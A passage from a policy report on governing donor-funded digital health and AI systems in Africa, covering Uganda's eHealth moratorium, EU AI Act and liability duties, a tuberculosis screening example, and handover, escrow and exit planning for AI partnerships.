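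The ministry launched the 2021 plan in May 2023, according to Clare Ashaba's *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (ICTworks, 2023). Ashaba was unsure that much would change, because this was "not the first time that the government has pronounced a moratorium". The phrase implies a second moratorium, but Ashaba gives no terms or reference number for one, so it may have been a statement at the launch rather than a formal order. It is also unclear whether or when the ministry lifted the first.

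### The case for a halt

McCann, a software developer who worked for UNICEF in Uganda, defended the order a month after it came out. One project might track medicine shortages in part of Moroto district with Samsung devices while a similar project in Gulu used BlackBerries, and the two probably could not share data. The ministry then had to consolidate the data, and it employed a young specialist to move dozens of old databases into DHIS2, the open-source system it had chosen for national health statistics. Another reader reported that in Tanzania one health centre might be running two phone trials for different programmes.

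A halt also gives a ministry bargaining power. A district offered free phones has little reason to refuse them, even if the next district has just accepted a different system. The ministry can more easily see both offers and tell a donor to use a system already in place. McCann thought large aid organisations would have to stop budgeting for their own brand of software.

The third argument is that a moratorium gives officials time to write rules. Labrique and colleagues suggest that the government may have lacked the technical staff to absorb so many projects, and officials who are busy reviewing new proposals cannot also write rules. Zere supported the order partly because eHealth raised questions of data protection in a largely unregulated sector, and Uganda did not pass its Data Protection and Privacy Act until 2019. Staff numbers also limit maintenance. If a ministry has enough staff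 to maintain five systems but admits fifty, the other forty-five depend on outsiders.

### Objections at the time

Most of the recorded objections are in the comments under McCann's post. One commenter had worked with a remote district in another East African country, where the health ministry had made every province adopt DHIS. The district had to give up a regional information system it used very effectively, and got an unfinished replacement that its staff did not trust or know how to use. This is one person's account, and it concerns a national mandate rather than a moratorium, but a moratorium that steers every project towards one approved platform could have the same effect.

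The commenter also feared that the barrier to entry would shut out small, innovative groups. Zere gives examples of who these might be. Students at Makerere University developed WinSenga, a smartphone app for checking the health of unborn babies, in 2011 and Matibabu, a needle-free phone-based malaria test, in 2012. There is no report that the order stopped either project, but a student team would find it harder than a United Nations agency to attend months of meetings and produce a national expansion plan.

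A related worry was that approval would depend on personal connections. UNICEF supported mTrac, helped the ministry recruit the consultant for the working group, and later supported the ministry's work on its strategies. These ties do not show favouritism, and mTrac's use of the ministry's own forms was a good reason to approve it. But a small ministry may have to take advice from the same organisations whose projects it is judging. Publishing each decision with its reasons, and keeping people with a stake in a project out of the vote, would take little effort.

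Another commenter, Jeff Takle, thought the ministry should set data standards and require every project to follow them, rather than dictate devices or software, because different users need different tools. This would have dealt with McCann's example of the Samsungs and BlackBerries without stopping either project, but it would not have settled who pays for the projects after the grant.

The later record also supports a separate objection, that the order had no end date. If a moratorium lasts until the ministry finishes a document, the ministry has no deadline. Meanwhile, useful projects are delayed along with poor ones, and people who cannot wait have a reason to start without permission. A fixed term, such as six or twelve months, would force the ministry either to publish its rules or to justify an extension.

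### Did fewer projects end up abandoned?

There appears to be no count of abandoned projects in Uganda before and after 2012. The main evidence on what followed is the Ministry of Health's 2021 plan, and it is discouraging. The ministry wrote that by 2020 the country had over 50 digital health innovations, backed by almost as many donors. It listed "unapproved and duplicated" information systems among its weaknesses, blamed them on inadequate legislation and regulation, and admitted that it lacked the capacity to check whether its partners followed standards for exchanging data.

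These passages suggest that the moratorium changed little, but the ministry may have repeated an old description without counting again. "Over 50" is also the number associated with the old map, and the plan's description of donor-funded pilots that stall when the money ends is nearly word for word the same as the 2017 strategy's. *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda* traces a similar complaint to the 2013 policy. The unapproved systems are firmer evidence, because they show that an approval rule did not keep them out.

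The survival of mTrac also does not show whether the moratorium helped. The ministry approved mTrac because it looked likely to last, and the project had millions of dollars in funding, so it might have survived without any moratorium.

Even a fall in the number of abandoned projects would be hard to interpret. Suppose 50 projects start before a moratorium and 40 collapse, then 10 start after it and 8 collapse. Clinics benefit from having far fewer abandoned systems, but the failure rate is still 80% and the ministry has not become any better at choosing projects. *E-Learning for Medical Education* also cites a World Health Organization finding that the overall number of pilots was falling while large-scale projects were increasing, so some decline in Uganda might have happened anyway. A fair test would need a list of projects with start and end dates, preferably from a neighbouring country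 as well.

### Registers, exit plans and licences that expire

A ministry can screen new systems without banning all pilots. In its 2017 strategy, Uganda's Ministry of Health planned a searchable database of all the eHealth work that donors proposed, were funding or had completed. Each project would have a charter stating its scope and deliverables, and a steering committee would check the charter against national priorities. Projects would pass through decision points, and only certified organisations using certified software could take part in the national system. The ministry also planned a guideline on sustainability, and described a sustainable service as one that no longer needs external funds. The 2021 complaint about unapproved systems suggests that these plans did not work fully, if the ministry carried them out at all. The strategy's appendix of pilots lists only six and gives no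 implementer for any.

A public register is the cheapest of these measures. It should record where each system runs, who hosts it, whom to call, and when its current funding ends. An official could then look up every system due to lose its funding in the next twelve months. Donors and developers have little reason to update an entry once they have left, so the hospital or district that uses the system should be responsible for updating it.

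A ministry can also refuse approval until the applicant has shown who will run the system afterwards and with what money. Government money in the project from its first year is better evidence than a written promise to pay, which was not enough in the case of SMS for Life. Exit plans also tend to assume that everyone will leave on schedule, and the American aid freeze of 2025 showed that this assumption is unsafe.

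With a time-limited licence, permission ends on a set date unless the ministry renews it. Somebody must therefore show at regular intervals that the system should keep running, whereas normally it would run until somebody objected. Renewals take staff time. A country with 50 systems and two-year licences would have 25 renewals a year, or about one every two weeks. Orphaned systems may have no developer left to apply, and if their permission lapsed, clinics could lose a useful tool overnight. The deployer should therefore be able to apply for renewal, and a refusal should start a planned withdrawal.

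These measures differ in what they would reveal about an AI system that is already in use.

| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on new projects | A pilot that needs permission to expand | Systems already installed; AI functions that arrive in an update to approved software |
| Public register | A system with no responsible owner, or one about to lose its funding | Wrong answers; systems that nobody declared |
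| Approval tied to an exit plan | A missing budget or host, if the ministry applies the rule to existing systems when they expand | Systems that never expand; a supporter's early departure; performance drift |
| Time-limited licence | An orphaned system, at the latest when its licence ends; drift, if renewal requires a new test on local patients | Drift between renewals; unlicensed systems |

A system can easily drift between licence renewals. A check every two years would have come far too late for the ward warning system in Kopanitsa's study. A licence can require routine monitoring but cannot replace it.

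The register is probably the best place for a ministry with few staff to start, because officials cannot license or review systems they do not know about. It should include systems already running, and hospitals should be able to declare these without penalty, since a fine would give hospitals a reason to hide them. The ministry can then introduce expiry dates, beginning with systems that influence diagnosis or treatment. A moratorium makes most sense as a short emergency measure while the ministry compiles the register.

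### Questions to answer before saying yes

The approving official should get the answers in writing. A trial in two clinics can go ahead with less detail than a national service, but even a small trial needs an end date and a way to stop.

1. Does another system already do this job? If so, the applicant should explain why extending it would not be enough.
2. What will the system cost each month at full size, and whose budget will pay on the day after the grant ends? A letter of intent is not a budget.
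3. What happens if the funder or developer leaves next month instead of in three years?
4. Who will monitor the system, report harm, update it and stop it? The answer should name a post for each duty, because individuals move on.
5. How accurate is it on local patients, with local equipment, and who did the testing? Results from another country are a reason to run a local test, but they do not replace one.
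6. Can the health service keep its data, and keep using the software, without the developer's cooperation?
7. How will staff do the work on the first day without the system?
8. Which later changes will need fresh approval? A supplier might replace the model, or add a diagnostic function to software that the ministry approved only for keeping records.
9. Does anyone advising on the decision work for, or receive money from, an organisation behind the project?
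10. On what date does permission end, and what evidence would justify renewing it?

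## Assigning each duty before the system goes live

An official who approves a system can require a named post for each duty, but someone must first decide which organisation should provide each post. The law settles part of this. European rules are among the most detailed, and a ministry outside Europe can copy much of their content into its contracts. However, most of these rules work well only while the developer still exists.

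### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices and AI that helps decide who gets public benefits. The Act uses the word provider for the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name, normally the developer. The provider must test and document the system and monitor its performance in use.

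The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital that deploys a system must follow the developer's instructions and choose people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The hospital must monitor how the system operates, make sure any input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must tell the developer first and then the authorities. If it cannot reach the developer, it takes over the developer's duty to report.

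With the developer gone, the hospital must still monitor the system, report problems and suspend use when necessary, but nobody is required to repair it. The monitoring duty is also limited by what the developer's instructions cover. If they don't mention checking accuracy on local patients, a hospital can follow them and still miss performance drift.

A deployer can also become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Around a handover, a ministry might put its logo on a donated X-ray reader, retrain the model when accuracy falls, or turn a general-purpose chatbot into a service that decides which patients are urgent. If the ministry only adds its logo, a contract can allocate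 the duties differently.

The original developer then stops being the provider but must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, spelled out this duty and made breaches punishable by fines. The duty does not apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the ministry with the chatbot might get no help.

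These rules give a hospital a reason not to repair an orphaned system, because retraining the model may turn the hospital from a deployer into the legal provider of software it did not write. This depends largely on whether the retraining counts as a substantial modification, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that official guidelines on this were still in preparation. The Act does not treat a change as substantial if the developer planned for it in the original assessment. A hospital should therefore ask the developer to list expected changes in that assessment, such as a different alarm threshold for each site.

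The July amendments postponed the duties in both articles to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An orphaned system in a private clinic could therefore stay outside the Act permanently, because nobody can change it.

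The AI rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Team-NB, an association of organisations that certify devices, notes that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework instead, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

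### Notice, surveillance and compensation

Since January 2025, Article 10a of European device law has required manufacturers to give at least six months' notice if they expect to interrupt or end the supply of a device whose loss could foreseeably cause serious harm. *Availability of MD and IVD*, from Luxembourg's Division de la pharmacie et des médicaments, explains that the notice goes to the national authority and to the distributors and health institutions that the manufacturer supplies directly.

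Six months' notice may be enough to find another supplier, but it could easily fall between a public hospital's yearly budget rounds. The rule also fits test kits better than software, because a company that keeps selling a program but stops maintaining it may have no interruption of supply to announce. It is also unclear what should follow a notice. Citeline's *Legal Overview Of MDR’s ‘Overly Broad And Vague Article 10a’* reports a German law firm's complaint that the article gives national regulators no clear measures to take.

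In Britain, the NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* puts the legal duty to keep a medical device safe on the developer, including post-market surveillance, the organised collection of evidence on a product in use. Hospitals have to help with this and assess any change the developer wants to make. They can report faults directly to the medicines regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. Systems that developers no longer support need careful monitoring because their performance is more likely to decline. The NHS also warns hospitals not to assume that the developer will bear full liability, because who is liable for harm from such technology remains unsettled.

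The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products that first go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. An injured patient can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer disproves it. This could help a patient whose tuberculosis the software missed.

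A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update and the product is still within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer that has stopped work on a product but can still update it may therefore be liable for not doing so. One that has handed over the code and given up its access has a better defence. But no contract can limit what a liable manufacturer owes an injured patient, and a hospital that substantially modifies the software may itself count as a manufacturer.

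The Directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, such as a model that a university gives away. Older products stay under the previous rules unless someone later modifies them substantially (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Member states must also write the Directive into national law. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

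### When the developer is insolvent, abroad or unknown

| Rule | Developer insolvent | Developer abroad | Developer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 25 and 26 | The hospital must still monitor, report and suspend; nobody has to repair | The developer needs a representative in the EU, who may be unable to repair anything | The hospital reports to the authorities but has no one to ask for documents or access |
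| Article 10a on devices | A company that fails suddenly gives no useful notice | Clinics outside the EU cannot count on notice | Nobody gives notice |
| UK guidance | The hospital manages an unsupported system alone | A UK representative can pass on reports but may be unable to repair anything | The hospital can still use the Yellow Card scheme |
| Product Liability Directive | The patient may get nothing | The importer or EU representative is also liable | A distributor is liable if it cannot name its supplier or another responsible company within a month |

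A patient seeking compensation may be worse off if the developer is known but bankrupt than if it is unknown. The distributor may have to pay if the patient cannot find out who is responsible for the product, but not if the developer is a known EU company with no money or insurance. The Directive allows member states to set up a special scheme for patients whose developer cannot pay, but does not oblige them to.

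Bankruptcy also puts the technical documents at risk. Under Article 18 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), each member state decides how authorities keep access to them if a developer goes out of business. The article does not give the same access to the hospital, which may need the documents to get the system repaired.

### Countries without such rules

The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive govern the EU market, so a clinic in Africa generally gains no rights from them by using European software. If the clinic's country has no law on AI or defective software, a harmed patient has to rely on general law, which usually requires showing that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what others do, so a hospital that doesn't monitor its AI may not look careless if no other hospital in the country does.

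A patient may win a case against a foreign developer and then be unable to enforce the judgment abroad. Some international organisations have immunity from local courts. The patient may instead bring the claim against the hospital or the nurse, because a local court can enforce a judgment against them, even if neither could have corrected the software.

A contract can fill some of these gaps. The ministry can ask for six months' notice of any withdrawal, a list of known failures, and access for testing, all of which European law expects from some developers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), by staff of American hospitals and suppliers, includes sample contract language and basic requirements for small and rural organisations. It also warns that some suppliers use one-sided terms to shift risk onto hospitals, so a ministry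 should not simply sign the supplier's draft. Even a good contract offers little protection if the company goes bankrupt, and it does not normally give patients the right to bring their own claims.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

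### Four answers to who should hold the duties

Legal responsibility can fall to an organisation that cannot act on it. In *Responsibility Across the AI Lifecycle*, a forum discussion on global health, Khaled El Iskandarani replied to Sabra (2026) by asking who is answerable when an AI-supported decision delays care, and how the people affected can report harm or obtain a remedy. The developer, the deployer, the funder or the state could be answerable.

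The case for making the developer responsible is that it can repair the system. The people who built a model are usually best placed to find out why it has started to fail, and one correction from them can reach every clinic. A developer that has to pay for harm also has a reason to test the system carefully before selling it.

But this duty ends if the developer closes. When a company collapses, as Babylon Health did, its promise to maintain software becomes a claim on an insolvent business. Making the duty permanent could backfire, because small companies and universities might stop supplying poor countries, or they might put the product into a subsidiary with no assets. Insurance can pay an injured patient after a bankruptcy, but it doesn't provide an engineer who understands the code.

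The hospital or health programme remains after the developers and funders leave. Its staff see the patients, know which machine took the X-ray, and can compare the software's answer with a laboratory result. They can also stop using the system the same day, without waiting for a company in another time zone.

A deployer may be able to notice harm without being able to understand or repair its cause. A small clinic may not even notice. Suppose it X-rays ten people with tuberculosis a year, using software with a sensitivity of 90%. The software should miss one of them on average, but by chance it will miss three or more in about one year in fourteen. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the clinic should expect three misses a year, but it could not tell this drop from bad luck using one year's results. The clinic also may not have chosen the system. If it is held responsible for every failure, a nurse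 who followed a wrong score may take the blame for a decision that a ministry and a donor made.

The argument for making the funder responsible is that, without its money, the clinic would not have the system and might have kept its old way of working. The funder also knew from the start when the money would end. It had the most influence over the other parties before it signed the grant, when it could have made its support conditional on an exit plan. On this view, a funder may leave, but it should first pay for the consequences.

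An open-ended duty would discourage organisations from funding care that nobody else will pay for. A foundation that was responsible for an X-ray reader for as long as anyone used it might buy bed nets instead, leaving clinics without a radiologist with no reader. Funders also have no authority over hospital staff, and they can disappear, as USAID did within months. A limited duty avoids much of this problem. The funder would set aside money at the start for either a handover or a planned withdrawal, pay for it, and then have no further obligation.

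The state is likely to outlast the other three. It can require hospitals and suppliers to report, combine results from clinics too small to see a pattern on their own, and order a system off the market. It also answers to the public, including patients who never agreed to a contract. If the state approved the system, it shares responsibility for exposing people to it.

Experience suggests that giving a state the duty does not ensure that it will do the work. Tanzania's ministry never found the money it had promised for SMS for Life, and Uganda's lacked the capacity to check whether its partners followed technical standards. A ministry that runs the clinics also has a conflict of interest, because reporting a dangerous system means admitting its own failure. A separate regulator reduces that conflict, but only if it has staff who can read the reports.

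These arguments apply to different duties, so a programme can divide the duties among several organisations. The deployer should monitor the system and stop it when necessary, because it treats the patients and can switch the system off. The developer should handle repairs for as long as it exists. The funder should pay for the exit, and the state should collect reports from all users and make sure that somebody takes over a duty when its holder disappears. When the work is divided, each party may assume another is doing it. To prevent this, the Health Sector Coordinating Council proposes a RACI chart, a table that shows for each task who does it, who answers for it, and whom they consult and inform. When partners are going to leave, the table also needs successors and dates.

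### A tuberculosis programme with a grant that ends in month 36

Suppose a health ministry in a low-income country outside the EU runs a national tuberculosis programme. The programme takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, one per person, in 25 clinics that have no radiologist. AI software reads each image. People it flags give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, and people it clears go home. The software reads its first patient's X-ray in month 1.

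About 2% of those screened, or 2,000 people a year, have tuberculosis. At the start, the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It therefore flags 1,800 people with tuberculosis and 19,600 without it, so the laboratory tests 21,400 samples a year and finds the disease in about one in twelve. The software misses 200 people. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would miss 400, and the clinics would not know because nobody tests the people it clears.

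The developer, a small company in an EU country, runs the software on servers it rents abroad. A private foundation pays for the licence, the servers and the salary of the programme's data officer until the grant ends in month 36. The country's medicines regulator registers medical devices but employs no AI specialist. The law does not require the developer to give the programme notice, documents or access, so the contract has to require them.

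Before month 1, the partners agree on the following table, which assigns each duty to a post. An attached sheet gives the name and phone number of the person currently in each post.

| Duty | Holder at the start | Successor | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accuracy and the share of X-rays flagged | Tuberculosis programme's data officer | Quality officer, national reference laboratory | Results by the 10th of each month; data officer on the ministry's payroll by month 30 |
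| Report harm to the regulator | Programme's patient safety officer | Ministry's head of clinical services | Two working days after learning of it |
| Warn other users of the software | Developer's head of safety | Devices officer, medicines regulator | Ten working days after confirming a fault |
| Repair and update the software | Developer's chief engineer | Lead engineer at a local software firm | Firm under contract by month 12; 30 days to repair a serious fault, with the system off until then |
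| Test each changed version on local X-rays | Head of the national reference laboratory | Head of radiology, teaching hospital | Before the new version reaches any patient |
| Stop the system | Programme manager | Deputy programme manager | Same day as the decision; practice run before month 1 |
| Control the servers and passwords | Developer's operations manager | Ministry's head of IT | Ministry has working access before month 1 and runs the account by month 24 |
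| Pay the running costs | Foundation's grant manager | Ministry's finance director | Money in the approved budget by month 30, or withdrawal begins |
| Answer patients who report harm | Head of each clinic | District health officer | First reply within 14 days |

The successor takes over when the holder's post ends or they stop doing the job, even if that is years before month 36. Each successor has to accept the duty in writing before month 1 and have time for it in their job description. A successor paid from the grant would leave on the same day as the funder. For the same reason, the data officer needs a place on the government payroll, which the data staff of Uganda's HIV programmes did not get.

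Some duties have to be kept separate. The developer does not test its own updates, and the laboratory reports its results to the regulator as well as to the programme. A programme manager may be reluctant to stop a system that looks good in the annual report, so each clinic head can stop using it locally without permission, and the regulator can order all the clinics to stop.

The budget deadline is month 30 because a planned withdrawal would take about six months. If parliament has not approved the money by then, the programme has until month 36 to train or hire people to read X-rays, or to change how it selects people for sputum tests. Without the month 30 deadline, everyone could keep hoping for an extension until the servers are switched off.

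The partners can test the table by imagining that one of them has left. Suppose the developer goes bankrupt in month 8. The local firm is not yet under contract, so nobody can repair the software. The data officer can still check it, so the clinics can keep using the unchanged version while the results stay good. If they do not, the programme manager stops it. But the servers are in the developer's name, and the hosting company may shut them down when the bill is overdue. A password alone would not prevent this, so the ministry also needs the right, from month 1, to take over the account and pay the hosting company directly.

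If the foundation withdraws without warning in month 14, the data officer's salary and the server payments stop together, and the ministry has no budget for either. The table lists a successor for the payments, but that successor would have no money to make them. The partners need a reserve outside the foundation's control, large enough to run the system for the six months that a withdrawal takes.

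A rehearsal can find problems that a paper test misses. In month 6, the data officer could take a week's leave while the laboratory's quality officer produces the monthly results alone. If the quality officer cannot log in or does not know which figures to compare, the programme still has 30 months of the grant left to fix the problem.

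## Handing over the means and the money to run the system

Besides naming a successor for each duty, a handover has to transfer the files, accounts and skills that the successors need, and replace the grant with another source of money. A ministry's head of IT cannot run servers that only the developer can log in to, and a finance director cannot pay a bill that is not in the budget.

### What has to change hands

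| Item | What the deployer should receive | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that the model learned in training, or a lasting right to use it | The software cannot produce an answer |
| Source code | The program that prepares each image or record, runs the model and shows the result, with instructions for building it | Nobody can repair a fault or connect a new machine |
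| Hosting accounts | Ownership of the server account and web address, with all passwords and encryption keys | The old owner, or an unpaid bill, can stop the service |
| Test data | Local cases with correct answers from the reference standard | Nobody can check a new version before it reaches patients |
| Validation reports | Results of every past test, good and bad, with the alarm threshold used | Nobody knows how accurate the system used to be |
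| Incident logs | A record of past faults, near misses and repairs | New staff have to rediscover old problems |
| Licences and contracts | Agreements in the deployer's name, including those for bought-in components | A supplier can refuse to deal with the deployer |
| Trained staff | Two people for each essential task, on the deployer's payroll | The system depends on one person staying in the job |

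The weights are of little use without the program that prepares the images. File format alone can change a model's output, as it did with Ong and colleagues' eye scans, so a hospital that has to guess how to prepare its images may get worse results from the same model. The alarm threshold is just as easy to lose, because it may be a single number in a settings file.

The deployer should keep some of its test data away from the developer. A new version trained on the test cases will do well on them even if it does badly on new patients. Because the data come from real patients, the deployer also needs a lawful basis for keeping the data and someone to control who sees it.

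Staffing is probably the hardest part to hand over. *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026) cites an assessment of digital health in 32 African countries in which the workforce was the weakest area. The deployer's staff need to do the work themselves for months while the developer's engineers can still answer questions, because a two-day course just before the developer leaves will not fix this weakness.

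A handover should also take access away. Former project staff may still have working passwords, and a funder may have negotiated its own access to the data. In Uganda, an agreement with the United States gives American officials real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years, according to reporting cited in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026). The agreement calls for aggregated data with names and other identifiers removed. The deployer should list everyone who can see its data, why they can see it, and when their access ends.

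### Open models, licensed products and internet services

How much of this package a deployer can get depends on the kind of model it uses. In *You cannot download a data centre*, Sadki (2026) describes AI sovereignty for a health ministry as the ability to choose, leave and judge a system. Sadki thinks most developing countries cannot hope to own the hardware behind advanced AI but can still control a model, because they can download one.

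The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so the deployer can save a copy and run that version for as long as it has a suitable computer, whatever happens to the developer. But the deployer has to find its own engineers, and nobody else is obliged to fix the model. The licence may forbid some uses, so the deployer should save a copy of that too.

An open model can still depend on a grant. In July 2026, the Gates Foundation committed $3,999,622 to adapt small open-source models for African classrooms (Gates Foundation, *Fab AI Foundation*, 2026). The grant averages about $138,000 a month over 29 months, ending in late 2028. Schools may be able to use the finished models after that, but someone else will have to pay for their upkeep. The grant is also meant to build up local education technology firms, which could eventually maintain the models if they have paying customers.

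The deployer of a licensed product installs a copy of the program, but the developer still owns the software and usually keeps the source code. Some programs regularly contact the developer's server to check that the licence is valid, and stop working if they get no reply. A permanent licence, like the ones BBC Media Action bought for its Indian phone services, should therefore include the technical means to run the program without that server.

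A deployer that uses a model over the internet has no copy it can run itself. A clinic, for example, sends a question or an image to the supplier's computers, which return an answer. If the supplier closes the account, raises the price or retires the model, the clinic cannot carry on with the old version. The deployer can still own its written instructions to the model, its test cases, a log of past answers, and software that can send the same request to a different supplier. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so the deployer should run its test cases on a second supplier's model once a year.

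A clinic with no engineer may be safer using an internet service, where a company maintains the servers and repairs security faults, than running an open model on a laptop that nobody updates. The clinic's main protection is then a contract with a fixed price and a long notice period, together with a way to do the work by hand.

### Source-code escrow

Most developers will not give one customer their source code while they hope to sell the product to others. Source-code escrow is a compromise in which the developer deposits the code with a third party, called an escrow agent. The agent keeps the code secret and releases it to the customer only under conditions that all three agree on in a contract. Common conditions are that the developer goes bankrupt, ends support or fails to repair a serious fault within a set time.

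For an AI system, the deposit should also include the weights, the settings, a list of the other software it needs, and either the training data or a precise description of the data. The developer should make a new deposit with every version. An independent engineer should then build the system from the deposit on a clean computer and compare its answers with those of the live system. Otherwise, the customer may not discover a missing file until after the developer has gone.

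Some countries restrict contract terms that take effect because a company is insolvent, and an administrator may want to sell the code to pay creditors. The customer has a second way to get the code if missed repairs also trigger its release. The contract must also give the customer permission to use and change the code, since having a copy does not by itself make either legal.

Even a complete deposit may be useless if nobody is ready to use it. Suppose again that the tuberculosis programme's developer goes bankrupt before the local software firm is under contract. An escrow agent could release everything the next morning, but a new team might need months to understand the program. Without the training data, it could repair the software around the model but could not retrain the model as its makers had. Without local X-rays with known answers, it could not tell whether its repair had made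 the system less accurate.

Escrow is therefore most useful to a national programme that already has engineers under contract. A small clinic would probably do better to spend the escrow agent's yearly fee on training a second member of staff. Escrow is also poorly suited to the largest internet services, because their suppliers are unlikely to deposit the weights for one ministry and few ministries could afford the computers to run them.

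### The ClinicMaster donation in Uganda

Uganda's health ministry received the source code of ClinicMasterMOH, an electronic record system for hospitals, as a donation, without having to wait for the developer to fail. This account comes from MUWRP, a biomedical research organisation in Uganda that helped pay for the system's development and arranged the donation. MUWRP is therefore describing its own work, and it doesn't say when the donation took place.

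MUWRP supports electronic records in 134 health facilities. Following ministry guidance, it moved 48 of them from UgandaEMR to ClinicMasterMOH. Kayunga Regional Referral Hospital began using ClinicMaster in its HIV clinic in 2017, extended it to the whole hospital in June 2022 and stopped using paper in May 2024. A hospital that no longer uses paper would have serious trouble if nobody could repair the software.

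Several kinds of support came with the code. Ministry staff join the original developers at "bootcamps", where they review reported faults, write and test fixes, and release a new version. MUWRP helped place IT officers at busy hospitals, including Kayunga, to handle everyday problems. Harder problems go to district teams, the ministry or the developers. MUWRP has also donated more than 800 computers and provided servers, internet connections and solar power.

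ClinicMasterMOH needs continual work even when hospitals are happy with it. It exchanges data with laboratory and national reporting systems, and a change in any of them can break the connection. MUWRP pays for changes through annual contracts. It concludes that "source code alone does not create ownership", which also requires documentation, skills, a budget and the authority to decide which changes come first.

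That conclusion is believable, partly because it makes the donation look less impressive. There is less evidence that the ministry could now manage alone. MUWRP states that the bootcamps make the transfer "operational rather than symbolic", but reports no version that ministry staff released without the original developers. It also does not say who would pay for the annual contracts if MUWRP left. It describes a fully government-led product as the next step, so the transfer appears unfinished.

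MUWRP trained new users by pairing them with experienced data staff whom PEPFAR supported. Uganda's government had not put such staff on its own payroll, so the most experienced users may be among the first to leave if that support ends.

### A rehearsal without the developer

The ministry and its partners could settle the question with a rehearsal, in which the deployer runs the system for a set period without help. The period should include the monthly tasks, such as paying the hosting company and checking accuracy, and two months would cover each of these twice. In the tuberculosis programme, the rehearsal could fill months 25 and 26, just after the ministry takes over the hosting account. This would leave time for a second attempt before the budget deadline in month 30.

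1. The partners agree beforehand on what counts as success, such as repairing a simple fault within two days.
2. The developer's staff give up their passwords, except for one sealed emergency account.
3. The deployer does all the ordinary work, pays the bills from its own budget, and writes down every request for outside help.
4. The partners stage events that might not happen by chance. They restore the system from a backup onto a different computer, send one key person on leave, and install a small update after testing it on local cases.
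5. For one day, a few clinics work without the system.
6. An independent person, perhaps from a university, compares the results with the agreed standard.

The developer should stay on call in case patients are in danger. If the developer has to step in, the deployer has failed that task and can try again after more training.

Some signs of failure are obvious, such as a backup that will not restore or a bill that nobody has authority to pay. Others are easier to miss:

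- Staff privately phone an engineer they know at the developer.
- The monthly accuracy report is late, or repeats last month's figures.
- Only one person can do an essential task, even if that person does it well.
- Clinics quietly stop using the system, so it has few faults to report.
- The IT team copes by working every evening, which it could not keep up for years.

If nobody reports a problem during a rehearsal, it may be because nobody was checking. To find out, the organiser can add a few harmless faults, such as an image in the wrong format, and see whether anyone notices.

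Staff may try harder than usual in a two-month trial if they know it is a test, and the trial is too short to show whether a ministry will pay its bills for years. A deployer that rents the model as an internet service cannot practise running it, and can only prepare for losing access to it by moving some of the work to another supplier or back to staff.

### What current partnerships publish about exit

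The largest new AI programmes for health in Africa are partnerships with the companies that make the models. Their published terms are clear about what the partners will provide but contain almost nothing about how a health service could leave. The table covers Horizon 1000 and two programmes that involve Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

| Partnership | What it offers | Period | Published terms on exit |
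|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1000: OpenAI and the Gates Foundation | $50 million in funding, technology and technical support | Aims to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028 | Nothing on costs or support after 2028 |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million in grants, Claude credits and technical support | Four years | No exit terms, though some datasets and tests will be public |
| Anthropic and Rwanda | Claude and its programming tool, Claude Code, with training and credits | Three years | Nothing on prices after the credits run out, or on exit rights |

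OpenAI calls Horizon 1000 a "pilot initiative" that will help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that earlier technology projects in developing countries struggled once their initial funding ran down, and that AI has ongoing maintenance costs. Semafor, which published the article, discloses that the Gates Foundation pays for one of its series.

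If Horizon 1000 reaches its goal of 1,000 clinics, its $50 million will come to $50,000 per clinic. Spread over three years, the $50 million averages about $16.7 million a year. The partners have not published how much of this would recur after set-up. If only 4% did, the yearly bill would be about $670,000, more than the roughly $600,000 a year for SMS for Life that Tanzania's ministry never took on. However, several countries might share the bill, and the $50 million includes technology that the partners may have valued above its cost to them.

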